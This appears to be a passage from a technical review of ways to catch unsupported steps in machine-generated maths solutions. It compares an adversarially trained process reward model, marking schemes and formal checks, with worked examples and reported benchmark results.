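The generator's errors became subtler during training. In one problem, a die's faces change depending on whether the first roll is odd or even. Early on, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly calculated a 2/6 chance of rolling a 2 after an odd roll and a 1/6 chance after an even one, but averaged the two equally and got 1/4. The correct answer is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one. Half of the reward model's training examples were correct steps and half were errors from current and earlier versions of the generator.

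#### How much it helped

To test the reward model, Juneja and colleagues used it to guide four other models, which could make up to five attempts at each step of a solution. They report that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with ReST-MCTS, the best earlier process reward model they tested. They also report a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of unfamiliar exam problems.

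The paper's detailed results don't match these figures. The plain average gain across the four models and five tests is about 2.3 points. On JEEBench it is 3.1, and the largest gain, 5.2, is on OlympiadBench. On MATH500, the test most like the training data, the new reward model did slightly worse than ReST-MCTS. So adversarial training seems to help on unfamiliar problems, but by less than the paper claims.

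The reward model also worked well for training. Gemma 3 12B reached 86.8% on MATH500 and 58.6% on JEEBench when trained with it, compared with 80.0% and 48.2% when trained on final answers. These results are much better than those in the AIME experiments, but Gemma could already solve 76.8% of the MATH500 problems, so there were plenty of good solutions to reward.

#### The errors it still missed

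In one example, a model has to evaluate (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. It cancels x − 1, substitutes 1 and gets 5. The cancellation is invalid because it divides by zero, and 5 is only the limit as x approaches 1. ReST-MCTS accepted the solution, while the adversarially trained model flagged it.

However, the new model repeatedly failed to detect when a solution applied a theorem without meeting its conditions. One solution applied Jensen's inequality, which in this case needs a concave function, to x/(1 + x²) for positive numbers that add up to 3. That function is concave only up to √3, and one of the numbers could be larger, so the step is unsupported even though its conclusion is true.

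Another solution used the alternating series test on the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n, where ⌊√n⌋ means √n rounded down. The test requires the signs to alternate from term to term, but here they stay the same for longer and longer runs. Juneja and colleagues rightly object to the use of the test, but wrongly describe the series as conditionally convergent. It diverges because the run with ⌊√n⌋ = k has 2k + 1 terms, each about 1/k in size, so every run changes the partial sum by about 2.

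They suggest that the generator struggles to produce errors about the conditions of theorems. The program that labels errors may also contribute, because it mainly looks for differences from the original step. If the generator changed "Pump 7 has a new valve" to "Pump 7 has a pressure gauge", the program should label the new step wrong, and graders need such examples. But if the generator changed the reason for a step and kept the conclusion, as in "Pump 7 is certified, since green pumps are certified", the program could easily miss the error. It could also label a valid step wrong because it differs from the original, which would teach the reward model to reject good work.

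### Comparing the remedies

| | Marking scheme | Formal check | Training on harder errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Reference solutions and a scheme for every problem | Translating every problem and the steps or proofs to be checked | Worked solutions and about 72 GPU-hours of training, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS |
| Ordinary prose | Can handle it, given a good scheme | Only what the translator can handle | Can handle it, though tests cover only maths and science |
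| Likely false passes | Bad proofs that follow the scheme's structure | Steps that depend on premises the translator added | Theorems used without their conditions |
| Likely false rejections | Skipped steps and unusual methods | Unstated common knowledge and incomplete citations | Valid steps that differ from the reference |

The available figures aren't enough to rank the three remedies, because none is for unsupported steps alone. ProofGrader's rates of 10.8% and 12.2% are for whole proofs and include every kind of error. Ansari and Liza's check of cited premises rejected about 15% of the steps that followed from the given facts, but those steps came from human-written logic proofs. The VeriLogic results and the main results for adversarial training are accuracies on final answers, so they give neither a false-pass rate nor a false-rejection rate.

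The choice therefore depends mostly on the material. A formal check suits the Pump 7 problem, since each fact can be written as a short formula and the solver would reject S3 immediately. A formal check would be much harder to apply to an olympiad proof, where a marking scheme is more practical if a reference solution is available. When there is neither a reference solution nor a reliable way to translate the steps into formulas, a better-trained reward model may be the only usable option of the three.

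The remedies can also work together. A scheme can identify the step the argument depends on most, and a solver can check that step even if the rest of the proof is too hard to translate.
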